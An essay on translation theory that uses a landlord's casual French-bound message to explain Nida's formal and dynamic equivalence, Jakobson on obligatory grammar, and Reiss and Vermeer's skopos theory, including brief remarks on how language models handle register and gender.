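# Skopos theory and equivalence norms in translation: what a translator should keep when no purpose is stated

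## What a request to translate leaves unsaid

A translator turns a text in one language, the source text, into a text in another, the target text. The two never match in every respect, and much of translation theory is a dispute over which respects matter. In 1964 Eugene Nida, an American linguist who worked with Bible translators, distinguished between matching the form and content of a message and matching its effect on readers. In the 1970s and 1980s the German scholars Katharina Reiss and Hans Vermeer argued that the translation's purpose, which Vermeer called its skopos (Greek for "aim"), should decide which respects matter. Later writers tried to restore some of the source text's authority. The dispute has a new practical side because people now give texts to language models with no more guidance than "translate this".

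A landlord in Chicago has written the following message:

> Hi Marie, heads-up: water's off Tues 9 to 12, 4th floor only. Sorry for the hassle! Dan

The whole instruction to the translator, human or machine, is "Translate into French". That fixes one property of the target text, its language. The English message has a good many others that a translator might want to keep:

- the facts: no water, on one day, for three hours, on one floor
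- the order, with the warning first and the apology after it
- the length, seventeen words
- the layout, a single run of text with a greeting and a signature but no subject line
- the register, meaning the level of formality and the tone suited to a situation and a relationship; "heads-up", "hassle" and the exclamation mark are all casual
- the apology, which is brief and light
- the names, both of them first names
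- the time format, "9 to 12", with no "a.m." and no "noon"
- the floor number, "4th"
- the effect on Marie, who should fill a jug on Monday night and not be cross with Dan

No French version keeps all of these. Some losses are trivial. For example, a French writer would probably put "de 9 h à 12 h", which changes the time format and, on a 24-hour clock, makes it clear that Dan means the morning. Other losses could send Marie to the wrong floor or offend her.

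### The floor and the pronoun

In North America the first floor is at street level. The Office québécois de la langue française, the Quebec government's language authority, explains in its entry *étage* that France now puts the "premier étage" one level above the street, while Quebec counts some multi-storey buildings from the ground, as the French did in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Dan's fourth floor is therefore the "troisième étage" to a reader from Lyon and may well be the "quatrième" to a reader from Montreal. Keeping the figure 4 risks sending the reader from Lyon one storey too high. Changing it to 3 gives that reader the right storey, but if Marie lives in the building, the button in her lift still reads 4. The rule "keep the facts" doesn't settle the choice, because the number and the place are both facts and the translator can't be sure of keeping both.

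The pronoun is harder, because English has only "you", while French has both "tu" and "vous" for a single person, and the choice between them depends on the relationship. Brown and Gilman, in *The Pronouns of Power and Solidarity* (1960), traced the polite form back to the fourth century, when Romans began to address the emperor in the plural. The habit spread down the social scale until superiors said "tu" and received "vous" in return. Much later, a principle that Brown and Gilman call solidarity gained ground, under which people who share a family, a profession or an outlook exchange "tu", and others exchange "vous". They gave a questionnaire to 50 French students in Boston in 1957 and 1958. For six pairings of unequal rank, such as employer and employee, only 11 per cent of the answers followed the old one-way pattern. The students were all men from professional families, so the figure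 is a poor guide to France as a whole, especially today. Power and solidarity are still useful for thinking about Dan and Marie. A landlord has some power over a tenant, but years of friendly messages might have brought them to "tu". Brown and Gilman note, however, that frequent contact alone is not enough.

Current advice on "tu" and "vous" still depends on hierarchy and closeness. In *Contextes d'emploi du vouvoiement et du tutoiement*, the Office québécois de la langue française recommends "vous" as the more prudent choice until somebody raises the question. It adds that "tu" at a first meeting is much more common in Quebec than in some other French-speaking regions, where people may take it as misplaced familiarity. The word "French" in the instruction doesn't specify a country, and both the floor and the pronoun depend on the country. Items on the list also conflict here. Dan's casual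 register is a reason to write "tu", but if Marie is a recent tenant from Lyon, the wish not to annoy her is a reason to write "vous".

Dan's English contains no "you", so a translator could avoid choosing between "tu" and "vous" by never addressing Marie directly. "Juste pour te prévenir" and "juste pour vous prévenir" are both natural ways to say "heads-up", and both need a pronoun, but "Désolé pour le dérangement" ("sorry for the disturbance") does not. A whole message without direct address would read more like a notice in the lobby than a text from Dan. The greeting would still indicate some level of familiarity, since "Salut" is more familiar than "Bonjour".

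"Désolé" also indicates the writer's gender, since it is the masculine form and a woman would write "désolée". Dan is usually a man's name, but a Danielle could sign that way too. Machine translation systems tend to choose a gender anyway. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in machine translation, evaluates two models on English texts that give no clue to a person's gender, and both translated such people as men far more often than as women. The masculine would probably be right for Dan, but it would be only a guess for a message signed "Alex".

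Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, give an example of both difficulties in one short sentence. Asked to translate "I am glad that you agree" into French without further instruction, a language model produced "Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord", with the formal pronoun and the feminine ending in brackets. When told that this was a casual, sarcastic message between female friends in a messenger chat, it produced "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement." The pronoun is now "tu", and the translation no longer has to mark gender because "super" has no feminine form. The model also added "Ah" and "finalement", which match nothing in the English. Whether those additions are gains or errors depends on what one thinks a translation has to preserve.

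### What a language must express

In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson gave the classic general account of such cases, using the English sentence "I hired a worker". A Russian translator has to find out whether the hiring was completed and whether the worker was a man or a woman, because Russian verbs come in pairs, one for completed actions and one for actions not completed, and the noun for "worker" is either masculine or feminine. The English speaker might find the question about the worker's sex irrelevant or even indiscreet. The Russian sentence, in turn, does not show whether the speaker "hired" or "has hired", or whether it was "a" worker or "the" worker. If an isolated sentence were translated back and forth between the two languages often enough, it could lose all its original content. The Geneva linguist Karcevski compared this loss to a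 series of bad currency exchanges.

Jakobson concludes that the main difference between languages is in what each one forces its speakers to express, because speakers of any language can add whatever else they want to say. He rejects the idea that some thoughts cannot be translated. A language that lacks a word can borrow one or build one, as the Chukchi of north-eastern Siberia did when they called a screw a "rotating nail". Words can also make up for missing grammar. Old Russian had a special form for exactly two of a thing, which can be translated into English with a number, as in "two brothers". Translation is harder when the target language has a compulsory category that the source language lacks, because the translator has to supply information that the source text does not contain. This is why pronouns of address are harder to translate from English into French than from French into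 English.

Jakobson allows one alternative to guessing. To put "She has brothers" into a language that distinguishes two from more than two, the translator can pick one of the two forms, or can write "She has either two or more than two brothers" and leave the decision to the listener. That sentence is accurate, but nobody would say it. The bracketed ending in "content(e)" works the same way. It keeps the openness of the English but sounds less natural, and a couple of such hedges would seriously damage the tone of a message as short as Dan's.

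The argument has two limits that matter for Dan's message. First, it concerns grammar, while the difficulty with the floor number is that people start counting floors in different places. French and English both have words for "third" and "fourth". Second, the argument is strongest for what Jakobson calls cognitive content, roughly the information in a message. He makes an exception for jokes, dreams, magic and above all poetry, where grammatical form itself carries meaning, and he holds that poetry allows only "creative transposition". Dan's text to a tenant is not a poem, but it is partly meant to convey goodwill, and extra words do that poorly. A footnote could tell Marie that the English is friendly and that its grammar does not decide between "tu" and "vous", but this would give her the information without the friendliness.

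Recent measurements suggest that facts survive translation more easily than tone. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, tested ten translation systems on 5,624 short scenarios built from film and television subtitles in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean. For each scenario, a language model wrote yes-or-no questions about whether the meaning was intact, whether the intention and tone came through, and whether the result suited the social situation, for example in its honorifics. All ten systems did best on meaning, less well on intention and tone, and worst on social fit. In one case, an Indonesian speaker tells Zhiya that they cannot change the past. The Korean version kept that meaning but passed only 2 of 23 checks, mainly because its tone was cold where the scene called for warmth. The size of the gap is uncertain, because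 a language model also did the scoring and the questions on social fit may simply have been stricter, but the order is harder to explain away because it was the same for every system.

### Words, sense and the missing brief

The oldest advice on what to keep offers a choice between word-for-word translation, which keeps each expression as close as possible to its counterpart in the source text, and sense-for-sense translation, which keeps the meaning of the whole but lets the wording change. In *De optimo genere oratorum* (46 BC), Cicero said that he had not translated two Greek speeches into Latin word for word, and that he saw his duty as weighing words out for the reader rather than counting them. In AD 395 Jerome cited Cicero in his own defence in *To Pammachius on the Best Method of Translating*. He gave the position its usual name when he said he translated "sense for sense and not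 word for word", except in Scripture, where he thought even the order of the words held a mystery.

The old advice to translate sense for sense rules out little that anyone would want to write for Dan's message. Nobody would translate "heads-up" with the French words for "heads" and "up". The Office québécois de la langue française likewise rejects "premier plancher", a piece-by-piece copy of "first floor", because "plancher" ordinarily means the surface one walks on or the structure between two storeys. Translating sense for sense is clearly better, but the advice leaves open how much belongs to the sense. Jerome's own quarrel was partly about this. When he translated a Greek letter from one bishop to another, his critics complained that he had put "dear friend" where the Greek had "honourable sir" and had left out a respectful title. Jerome called these changes trifles, but his critics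 considered them falsifications. The choice between "tu" and "vous" for Marie involves much the same disagreement about register.

Eusebius of Cremona, a monk who knew no Greek, asked Jerome to translate a Greek letter from one bishop to another for his own use, and to simplify the argument so that he could follow it more easily. Jerome did so and asked him to keep the translation private. Eighteen months later somebody took it from Eusebius's desk, and it reached readers in Jerusalem who wanted to know exactly what the letter said. They judged it as an exact rendering, although Jerome had written it as a reading aid.

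Translators now call what Eusebius gave Jerome a translation brief, though some call it a commission or specifications. It is the client's statement of what the target text is for, who will read it, in what medium and under what conditions. The German translation scholar Christiane Nord holds in *Defining translation functions* (1997) that the target text's function in its readers' situation should govern the translator's decisions. She presents this as an aim for training, not as a description of what translators usually do. Clients often supply very little information, sometimes only a language and a deadline.

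One more line from Dan would help a lot. If it said that Marie comes from Montreal and the two have been friends for years, the pronoun would be easy to choose and the floor number nearly as easy. If it said that a lawyer needs the message as evidence that Dan gave proper notice, the translator should keep "4th", perhaps with a note, and report the casual tone rather than recreate it for Marie. Dan has said neither. A translator can ask if there is someone to ask and time to wait for the answer. A translator who goes ahead without asking has to choose a floor number and either choose a pronoun or avoid needing one, and Dan, who may know no French, will probably not notice that there was anything to decide. Which properties of a source text should survive when nobody says what the translation is for?

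## 1964 to 1986: Nida's formal and dynamic equivalence

Nida thought that what a translator should keep varies from one translation to the next. In *Principles of Correspondence* (1964), he accepts that no translation can match its source text in every detail, though its overall impact can come fairly close. He borrows Constance West's comparison of the translator to a debtor who has to repay the same sum in different money. Most of the chapter is about what a translation has to preserve to count as equivalent to its source.

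Nida attributes the differences between translations to the message, the purposes of the author and the translator, and the audience. Messages vary in how much their form matters. He thinks the content of the Sermon on the Mount matters far more than its style, but that form needs a higher priority in the Old Testament's acrostic poems, where the openings of the lines follow a pattern. The translator's purpose can also differ from the author's. A San Blas storyteller wants only to amuse his listeners, but an ethnographer may translate the same stories to give readers insight into the San Blas character.

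Audiences vary in how much they can take in, which Nida calls their decoding ability. He distinguishes four levels:

- children, whose vocabulary and experience are limited
- new literates, who follow speech easily but have trouble with print
- average literate adults, who manage both
- specialists, such as doctors or theologians, who are reading within their own field

Audiences also want different things from a translation. Someone reading for pleasure needs a different kind from someone who has to assemble a complicated machine.

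Nida goes further in another passage from the same book, *Criteria to be Used in Judging Translations* (1964), arguing that accuracy means nothing apart from what the intended readers understand. A rendering can therefore be accurate for one group and inaccurate for another, as with Dan's floor number in Montreal and Lyon. The weakness of this view is that the translator would seem to be at fault even when a reader misunderstands through carelessness. Nida leaves some room for such cases by referring to how far the message gets across or "should presumably" get across, so the translator can consider a reasonable reader as well as the actual one.

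### Formal equivalence

A translator who aims at formal equivalence tries to match the message itself, both its form and its content. Poetry becomes poetry, a sentence becomes a sentence, and a concept becomes the corresponding concept. Nida lists what such a translator tries to reproduce:

- grammatical units: nouns become nouns and verbs become verbs, phrases and sentences stay whole, and punctuation, paragraph breaks and the indentation of verse stay where they were
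- consistent word use, or "concordance": each term in the source text has the same counterpart throughout
- meanings in the source context: idioms stay more or less literal, so that readers can see how the source text drew on the culture around it

Where the target language needs an extra word, the translator can mark it with brackets, or with italics as the King James Bible does. Nida's typical case is a "gloss translation" of a medieval French text for students of early French literature who don't know the language. These students accept many footnotes because they want to see how the text works.

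The value of these rules depends on the reader, as consistent word use shows. A reader of Plato may well want each key term to have one fixed English counterpart, as in Benjamin Jowett's translation, in order to follow how Plato builds a philosophy on particular words. The *Concordant Version* of the New Testament applied the same rule so strictly that Nida found some passages close to meaningless. Puns usually cannot be reproduced, although English happens to have a matching pair for Genesis 2:23, which derives the Hebrew *isshah*, "woman", from *ish*, "man". Nida nonetheless calls formal-equivalence translations "perfectly valid" for certain messages and audiences.

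### Dynamic equivalence

Nida borrowed a phrase for dynamic equivalence, "the principle of equivalent effect", from a BBC discussion in December 1953 between two translators of the Gospels, the classicist E. V. Rieu and the vicar J. B. Phillips. In the printed version, *Translating the Gospels* (1955), Rieu calls this principle the translator's lodestar. He explains that the best translation is the one whose effect on a modern audience is nearest to the effect of the original on its first audience. His example is *mon chou* ("my cabbage"), which married couples in French novels often call each other. Rieu doubts that a French reader finds this at all funny, but the literal translation makes English readers think that the French are silly.

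Under Nida's definition of dynamic equivalence, readers of a translation should have substantially the same relationship to the message as the original readers had. To achieve this, the translator aims for complete naturalness, and readers shouldn't need to know the source culture to follow the translation. Someone who knows both languages and cultures well should fairly be able to say of the result, "That is just the way we would say it."

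Nida also describes such a translation as "the closest natural equivalent to the source-language message", and he explains each word. "Equivalent" ties the target text to the source text. A translator may not simply write a new message on the same subject, because the result has to reflect clearly what the source text means and intends. "Natural" concerns the target language, and covers three kinds of fit:

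- The wording has to fit the language and culture as a whole. If a language has no noun for "love", "God is love" may have to become "God loves".
- It has to fit the context of the message. "Iron oxide" is a correct term for rust, but it would be out of place in a Bible.
- It has to fit the readers, with their experience and their decoding ability.

"Closest" connects the two requirements. Among the natural ways of putting something, the translator should pick the one nearest to the source text.

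The phrase doesn't specify how much closeness a translator should give up for naturalness. A commentary on the website Bible Research suggests that the real difference between Nida and more literal translators is that he wants a translation to be as natural as possible, while they want it only as natural as necessary. Nida does say that meaning has priority when a translator can't keep both meaning and style, but he warns against applying this rule mechanically, especially to poetry.

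### What the examples keep and give up

In Romans 16:16 Paul tells the Christians in Rome to greet one another with a holy kiss. A formal-equivalence translation keeps the "holy kiss" but is harder to read, because most readers will need a footnote to learn that this was a customary greeting at the time. Phillips wrote "give one another a hearty handshake all around", and Nida comments that he did so "quite naturally". This version keeps the instruction to greet one another, the warmth and the physical contact. It loses the kiss, and with it a fact about early Christian life, as well as "holy", for which "hearty" is a poor substitute. Yet Nida himself objects to anachronisms such as "mentally distressed" for "demon possessed", because the modern term falsifies life in another period. It is hard to see why the same objection does not apply to a handshake in first-century Rome.

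"White as snow" is less troublesome. Some peoples do not know snow and call very white things "white as egret feathers". A translator who uses that phrase keeps both the intense whiteness and the ease of a familiar comparison. Losing the snow does no harm if it serves only as a measure of whiteness, but the substitution would fail if the source text went on to say that the snow melted.

A natural idiom can also add meaning that is not in the source text. Nida recommends translating "repentance" into Shilluk, a language of Sudan, with the local expression "spit on the ground in front of". It comes from a custom in which plaintiff and defendant spit on the ground after the trial and punishment to show that all is forgiven and that nobody can bring the accusations into court again. The expression gives Shilluk readers a vivid idea of a settled quarrel, but it also adds a legal setting that is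 absent from the Greek.

With John 1:6 the adjustments are mostly grammatical. Nida wanted translators to break a sentence down into simple underlying statements, which he called kernels, a term from Noam Chomsky's grammar. They would transfer these to the target language and only then work on the style. "The will of God" and "the creation of the world" look alike, for example, but God does the willing, while the world is the thing that somebody creates. Jeremy Munday's textbook *Introducing Translation Studies* (2016) sets out Nida's stages of transfer for the Greek sentence *egeneto anthrōpos, apestalmenos para theou, onoma autō Iōannēs*:

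1. Literal transfer: "became/happened man, sent from God, name to-him John"
2. Minimal transfer: "There came/was a man, sent from God, whose name was John"
3. Literary transfer, in the American Standard Version of 1901: "There came a man, sent from God, whose name was John"
4. Literary transfer, in Phillips's version of 1958: "A man, named John was sent by God"

The literal stage keeps the Greek word order but breaks English grammar. The minimal stage restores the grammar by adding words such as "there" and "whose", so its words no longer match the Greek one to one. The American Standard Version (1901) changes little more. It still puts the man's arrival first and his name last, but it sounds formal and rather old-fashioned. Phillips keeps the man, the name and the sending, using eight words where the American Standard Version has eleven. However, he drops the arrival and moves the name forward,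 so the sentence no longer builds up to "John".

Working from kernels more often makes a text longer. Felber (2023), in *Functional equivalence*, traces how Nida's advice affected translations of Mark 1:4, where John the Baptist preaches a baptism of repentance for the forgiveness of sins. Nida and his colleague Robert Bratcher treated the nouns as actions and asked who performs each one: John baptises, the people have sinned and repent, and God forgives. In Bratcher's Good News Bible of 1966, John therefore tells people to turn away from their sins and be baptised, "and God will forgive your sins". The verse has 13 words in Greek. Felber counts 30 in the Good News Bible and 37 in the Living Bible of 1971, but 20 in the New International Version, which is usually more literal. Some of the growth therefore comes from writing in English. The rest makes the verse clearer, but it also suggests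 a sequence of repentance, baptism and forgiveness that the Greek nouns leave open. Felber, who criticises Nida on theological grounds, concludes that such translations can become less reliable as they become clearer, because more of the translators' own theology goes into them. Jakobson's Russian translator also had to add information, but only because Russian grammar required it, whereas English grammar allows "baptism of repentance".

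### Can anyone compare the effects?

The best-known objection to equivalent effect is older than Nida's theory. In 1861 the poet and critic Matthew Arnold advised translators of Homer not to aim for the effect the *Iliad* had on its first hearers, because nobody can tell what that effect was. He told them instead to ask scholars who know Greek and have a feeling for poetry whether the translation affects them much as the original does. Nida quotes Arnold as holding nearly the opposite view. According to Bible Research, Nida relied on a secondary source and so credited Arnold with a view that Arnold had described in order to reject.

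Munday reports that two later critics, van den Broeck and Larose, also considered equivalent effect impossible. Munday asks how anyone would measure the effect, and on whom. The British theorist Peter Newmark called the success of equivalent effect "illusory". No modern reader of a printed Homer will respond as listeners in ancient Greece did to a performance.

Even if historians knew how the first readers responded, a translator might not want to reproduce their response. The New Testament scholar D. A. Carson, writing in the Evangelical Review of Theology (1985), supports the careful use of dynamic equivalence, but he asks whether a translator should try to alienate people today if a letter by Paul alienated most of its first readers. Carson would limit equivalence to language. The translator removes linguistic obstacles that the first readers did not face and leaves the response to the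 new readers.

Nida had conceded part of this in 1964, when he wrote that one is not always sure how the original audience responded. In 1969 he and Charles Taber wrote that the response "can never be identical" and asked only for a high degree of equivalence. In *Theories of Translation*, Nida (1991) says that, at a minimum, readers should be able to understand and appreciate how the first readers understood the text and possibly responded to it. At a maximum, they should respond in essentially the same way, emotionally as well as intellectually. He applies the minimum to English translations of West African healing incantations, where he considers an equivalent response practically impossible, and the maximum to some of Heinrich Heine's poems. This is a sensible retreat but a large one, because a literal version with good footnotes could meet the minimum, and that is more or less what Nida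 had called a gloss translation.

The objection is weaker for everyday messages, which don't require the translator to reconstruct the feelings of ancient Greeks. Dan clearly wants Marie to be ready for the water cut and to stay on good terms with him. If Marie reads the message only in French, the English has no original audience whose response the translator could match, so the translator has to work from the effect Dan evidently intended.

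### Foreign customs and the form of words

The American theorist Lawrence Venuti objects to natural-sounding translation on cultural grounds. He calls it domestication, and Munday quotes him describing it as "an ethnocentric reduction of the foreign text" to the receiving culture's values. This objection clearly applies to Nida's example of translating the biblical "holy kiss" as a handshake.

Nichols (1996), in *Translating the Bible*, raised a related objection from his experience teaching in Indonesia in the late 1970s. His seminars covered how New Testament writers used the Old Testament language of worship, and his students, few of whom were strong in Greek or Hebrew, worked from a new Indonesian translation based on dynamic equivalence. The translators had often replaced this language with explanations, and had added it where the Greek had none. In 1 Corinthians they regularly added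 *ibadah*, "worship", to specify what sort of gathering Paul meant, although according to Nichols, Paul never applies the language of temple ritual to Christian gatherings. The translation might have suited first-time readers, but it was no use for studying how the New Testament writers used the language of worship.

Carson gives cases in which a natural replacement in one passage causes problems in another. If a translator has the guests at the Last Supper sit at a table instead of reclining, readers will struggle to imagine how John could lay his head on Jesus's breast. For a people that sacrifices pigs and has never heard of sheep, a translator might replace "the Lamb of God" with "the swine of God", but would then have to decide what to do about the lambs that the Israelites sacrificed and the passages in which pigs are unclean. Carson would keep the lamb, invent a word for it if necessary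 and add a short note.

Nida would probably have agreed that the lamb should stay, since he lists the Lamb of God, with the Pharisees and Solomon's temple, among the foreign things that no translator can remove from the Bible. He also mentions West African readers who disapprove of the disciples for spreading branches in front of Jesus as he rode into Jerusalem, because their custom is to clear a chief's path of all litter. He recommends explaining such differences in a footnote. He and Taber also warn against turning the Pharisees and Sadducees into present-day religious parties.

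Other replies defend adaptation itself. Munday notes that it is common, and cites Arabic translations of Harry Potter in which a kiss on the cheek becomes a wave and a goodbye. The article *Towards a Better General Theory of Equivalent Effect* (1996) also accepts cultural adaptation as legitimate, though it denies that dynamic equivalence is the only proper method. A common practice can still do harm, and whether it does depends largely on whether the changed detail matters later in the text or to what the reader wants to know. The missing kiss probably matters little to a child, but somebody studying how British teenagers say goodbye would learn something false. Literal translation is not automatically fairer to a foreign culture, as Rieu's cabbage example shows.

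Translators can also use equivalent effect to justify large omissions. Phillips left out the genealogies of Jesus in Matthew and Luke because he thought a string of possibly unknown Jewish names would have the wrong effect on modern readers, though he told Rieu that he might be mistaken. Rieu warned against writing down to readers, and thought there was good reason to believe that the first audience had found the Gospels just as difficult. Nida thought that excessively free translations might be "more dangerous" than excessively literal ones, because a clever translator can conceal a slant, but he considered the literal ones "more ruinous" because hardly anyone can use them.

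Nichols's other main complaint is that dynamic equivalence underestimates how closely form and meaning depend on each other. Qian Hu gave a small example in 1993, which Munday repeats. The closest Chinese equivalents of "animal", "vegetable", "mineral" and "monster" are *dòng wù*, *zhí wù*, *kuàng wù* and *guài wù*. All four contain *wù*, "object", so they echo one another as the English words do not. A translator who picks the best equivalent for each word can therefore create an effect that was not in the source text. Newmark goes further for "expressive" texts, where he wants the translator to stay faithful to the author even if readers don't understand.

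Nida thought that form matters. In 1964 he wrote that a translator who keeps the content and ignores the form usually produces "flat mediocrity", and in 1991 he wrote that "form itself carries so much meaning" that a translator cannot separate it from content. The translator therefore has to judge which forms matter in each text. The German scholar Werner Koller tried to organise this judgement by listing separate kinds of equivalence.

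### From "dynamic" to "functional"

In *From One Language to Another* (1986), Jan de Waard and Nida replaced the term "dynamic equivalence" with "functional equivalence". They explained, in a passage Nichols quotes, that people had misunderstood "dynamic" as referring to anything that might have special impact and appeal, and that some Bible translators had seriously violated the principle as a result. They added that they meant nothing essentially different by the new term.

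Nigel Statham, a former translation consultant for the United Bible Societies, thinks they were wrong about that. According to Felber's summary, Statham reads the 1986 book as being about equivalence of meaning and no longer about the audience's response. Felber sees more continuity. Nida had recommended functional substitutes as early as 1947, and in 1984 he still wanted translators to test how people who knew only one language reacted to a text. In a revised edition of 1990 he used the two terms interchangeably. The evidence favours Felber on what Nida had in mind, particularly since the maximum Nida set in 1991 is still a similar response. Statham's distinction is still useful in practice, because a translator can often work out what an idiom does in a sentence without knowing how anybody in antiquity reacted to it.

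### The purpose Nida takes for granted

Nida's chapter offers a default for requests like Dan's, which state no purpose. He writes that the translator's purposes are usually assumed to be similar to the author's, or at least compatible with them. He cites Leonard Forster's definition of a good translation as one that serves the same purpose in the new language as the original did in its own. On this assumption, the translator follows the author's purpose, and the message and likely readers determine how much of the form to keep. Dan's French message should then warn Marie and apologise as a friendly French-speaking landlord would.

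The purpose of a translation was seldom in doubt in Nida's own field. Marlowe (2012), in *Against the Theory of ‘Dynamic Equivalence’*, a hostile critique, notes that Nida ran the translations department of the American Bible Society from 1946 to 1980 and was mainly concerned with missionaries translating for peoples who were meeting the Bible for the first time. Nida held that the real test of a translation was whether non-Christians could understand it. Marlowe replies that the Bible belongs in a church, where teachers can explain the difficult parts. Edwin Gentzler objects that dynamic equivalence serves to convert readers to Protestant Christianity. Both critics dispute what a Bible translation is for at least as much as how to translate. Nida's three factors would allow him to concede much of Marlowe's point, since a congregation with teachers is a different audience from people who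 have never met a missionary. Felber quotes a 1976 passage in which Nida accepts that different groups may need quite different translations of the same text.

The default fails when the translator wants something that the author did not, as the ethnographer did with the San Blas stories. Nida writes that the translator's purposes are then the primary ones to consider in studying the kind of translation that results. He offers this to explain existing translations. Vermeer later made purpose the rule for producing new ones and rejected equivalence as the general standard.

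## 1971 to 1989: Reiss's text types and Vermeer's skopos theory

In *Möglichkeiten und Grenzen der Übersetzungskritik* (1971), "possibilities and limits of translation criticism", Katharina Reiss wanted to give reviewers reliable criteria for judging translations. She proposed that they start from the type of text. Translators had often done this in practice. An early example is Jerome's exception for Scripture, which *Text Typology and Skopos Theory* cites. The German translation scholar Kußmaul nevertheless credits Reiss with the first functional model of translation in Germany. She based it on the psychologist Karl Bühler's view that a linguistic sign represents something in the world, expresses the speaker's attitude to it, and prompts the hearer to react.

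A text can do all of this at once, but Reiss thought that one function usually dominates, and that the translator should preserve whatever that function depends on. The result is a classification into text types, which Munday (2016) sets out in *Functional Theories of Translation*, a chapter of his textbook:

- Informative texts represent objects and facts. The translator keeps the content and may change the form.
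- Expressive texts convey the author's attitude, often through artistic form. The translator keeps that form, even where this costs some literal meaning.
- Operative texts appeal to readers to do something. The translator keeps the effect on behaviour and may change content and form to get it.

A news item reporting that unemployment rose to 1.3 million in January is an informative text. The figure and the month have to be right, but the word order hardly matters. The example comes from Reiss's later book with Vermeer, *Towards a General Theory of Translational Action*, published in German in 1984 and in English in 2013.

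The book's example of an expressive text is a line from Baudelaire's poem "À une passante", "Moi, je buvais, crispé comme un extravagant." French can stress "I" by putting *moi* in front of *je*. German has only *ich*, so the translator Friedhelm Kemp added *aber* ("however") for stress and wrote "Ich aber trank". The critic Jürgen von Stackelberg complained about the added word. Reiss defends it because German uses such particles for emphasis and because the phrase keeps almost exactly the rhythm of the French. A word with no counterpart in the source text can therefore bring the translation closer to the form of the poem.

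The German railway sign "Überschreiten der Geleise verboten" is a simple operative text. "It is forbidden to cross the lines" gives English readers the same information, but it sounds odd on a sign. An English railway would write "Don't cross the lines", and a translator who wants to keep people off the track should prefer that wording.

Many texts combine several functions. When Cicero defended Sextus Roscius, his speech had to inform the judges that Roscius was not guilty, persuade them to acquit him, and show off Cicero's skill as an orator. Cicero dictated the speech for publication only after the trial, when there was nobody left to persuade and his skill became the main attraction. A modern translator can reproduce the structure of the speech or try to make readers feel that Roscius must go free. Vermeer warns against attempting both, since the result would be one more indigestible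 classic. He points out that sentences in modern German average 13 to 16 words and Cicero's about 30, while some German translators, who kept every full stop, reached 39.

Cicero's speech also shows a limit of the typology, since its dominant function could change with hardly any change to the text. A translator can use Reiss's types to decide what to protect if the target text is to do the same job as the source text, which she took to be the normal case. Her 1971 book treated translations with a special function as exceptions, and in *Type, Kind and Individuality of Text* (1981) she still wrote that translation "ordinarily aims" at a functionally equivalent text. Vermeer began from the exceptions and treated constant function as one case among others.

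### Translation as a purposeful action

Vermeer developed his theory in a lecture course at Germersheim in 1976 and 1977 and outlined it in 1978 in *Lebende Sprachen*, a journal for professional translators. According to Christiane Nord, who translated Reiss and Vermeer's 1984 book into English, German scholars paid the theory little attention until the book came out. Vermeer wrote the book's general first part, and Reiss wrote the second, which fits her text types into his framework. Nord adds that many newcomers have thought Reiss founded the theory because the book lists the two names alphabetically.

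Vermeer's argument starts from a definition of action. In *Skopos and Commission in Translational Action* (1989; reprinted in Venuti's *The Translation Studies Reader*, 2012), he calls behaviour an action only if the person could in principle explain why they did this and not something else. Such an explanation can always be stated as an aim. Translating is an action, so it has an aim, and the translator should choose the means that serve it. Chesterman, reviewing a later book by Vermeer, describes the skopos as the ultimate cause of what the translator does.

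The definition shows only that a translator has some aim, which might be to copy the source text as exactly as possible. To make the new readers central, Vermeer also needs the premise that a text makes sense only to somebody in a situation. The readers of a translation live in a different situation from the first readers, with different knowledge and habits, so the translator has to ask what the text can do for them there.

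The 1984 book illustrates the priority of aims with two colleagues who meet in the morning. The man may say "Good morning", tip his hat or remark on the weather. Which of these he does matters less than whether she recognises it as a friendly greeting. In the same way, Reiss and Vermeer hold that achieving the purpose of a translation matters more than carrying it out in a particular manner. They write this as:

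Trl = f(Sk)

In the formula Trl = f(Sk), Trl is the translation and Sk is its skopos, or purpose. The formula means that if the purpose changes, the translation should change too, even if the source text stays the same. A companion formula, Sk = f(R), makes the purpose depend on the recipients, R. Neither can be used to calculate anything, and Reiss and Vermeer themselves call them "pseudo-formulas".

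The first chapter of Genesis shows how much a translation can depend on its purpose. If it is translated as a magical text, the sound of the words matters more than their meaning. If it is translated as an aesthetic text, the translator follows the target culture's idea of beauty, even if that means departing from the wording. A translator who wants to inform readers about the content concentrates on the meaning, but will still write differently for theologians and for the general public. Reiss and Vermeer conclude that no text has a single correct translation. They say that in translation the end justifies the means, but add that the purpose itself must be justifiable, without specifying to whom.

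### The text as an offer of information

Vermeer wanted a theory of translation that covered work people commission, such as children's versions of *Don Quixote*. He mainly opposed the idea that a translator only decodes a message and encodes it again in another language. On that view, a translator would not be justified in turning the novel into a children's book.

Vermeer describes a text as an "offer of information" because readers and listeners decide what to make of it. In one of the book's examples, somebody at a window remarks that it is raining, perhaps only to break the silence. The other person cries that the garden chairs are still outside. The speaker had not meant to say anything about chairs, but the listener took that information from the remark.

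A translation is then an offer of information in one language and culture about an earlier offer in another:

Trl = IOₜ(IOₛ)

IO stands for the offer of information, and the small letters stand for target and source. This formula includes the source text, which Trl = f(Sk) leaves out. A review or a summary is also an offer of information about a text, but its writer openly presents it as one. A translator usually writes as if the target text were the first offer. Where the author wrote "I meant", the translator writes "I meant", without adding that these are the author's words.

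A translator's choices depend on what the new audience presumably wants or can accept. In the English version of Roman Polanski's film *The Fearless Vampire Killers*, an old vampire grins at a cross because he is Jewish. In the German version, he says he is too old for it to work. The literary scholar Gunter Grimm, whom Vermeer quotes, suspects that the people who dubbed the film wanted to avoid associations with recent German history. The cross still fails, but the joke is lost. Vermeer uses the scene to show how strongly expectations about an audience influence a translation. Those expectations explain the change but hardly justify it, since German viewers might have preferred the joke.

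### The rules and their order

Vermeer's 1978 article contained three rules. Schäffner (1998), in *Skopos theory*, an encyclopedia entry, summarises them, and the 1984 book keeps them in the same order of rank:

1. The skopos rule: the purpose of the translation determines how the translator translates.
2. The coherence rule: the target text must make enough sense to its readers, given their situation and what they know.
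3. The fidelity rule: the target text must also be coherent with the source text.

The book places two statements between the skopos rule and the coherence rule. The first is that a translation is an offer of information about another offer of information. The second is that the process is not reversible, so translating back would not recover the source text. Vermeer regards the first more as a description than as a rule.

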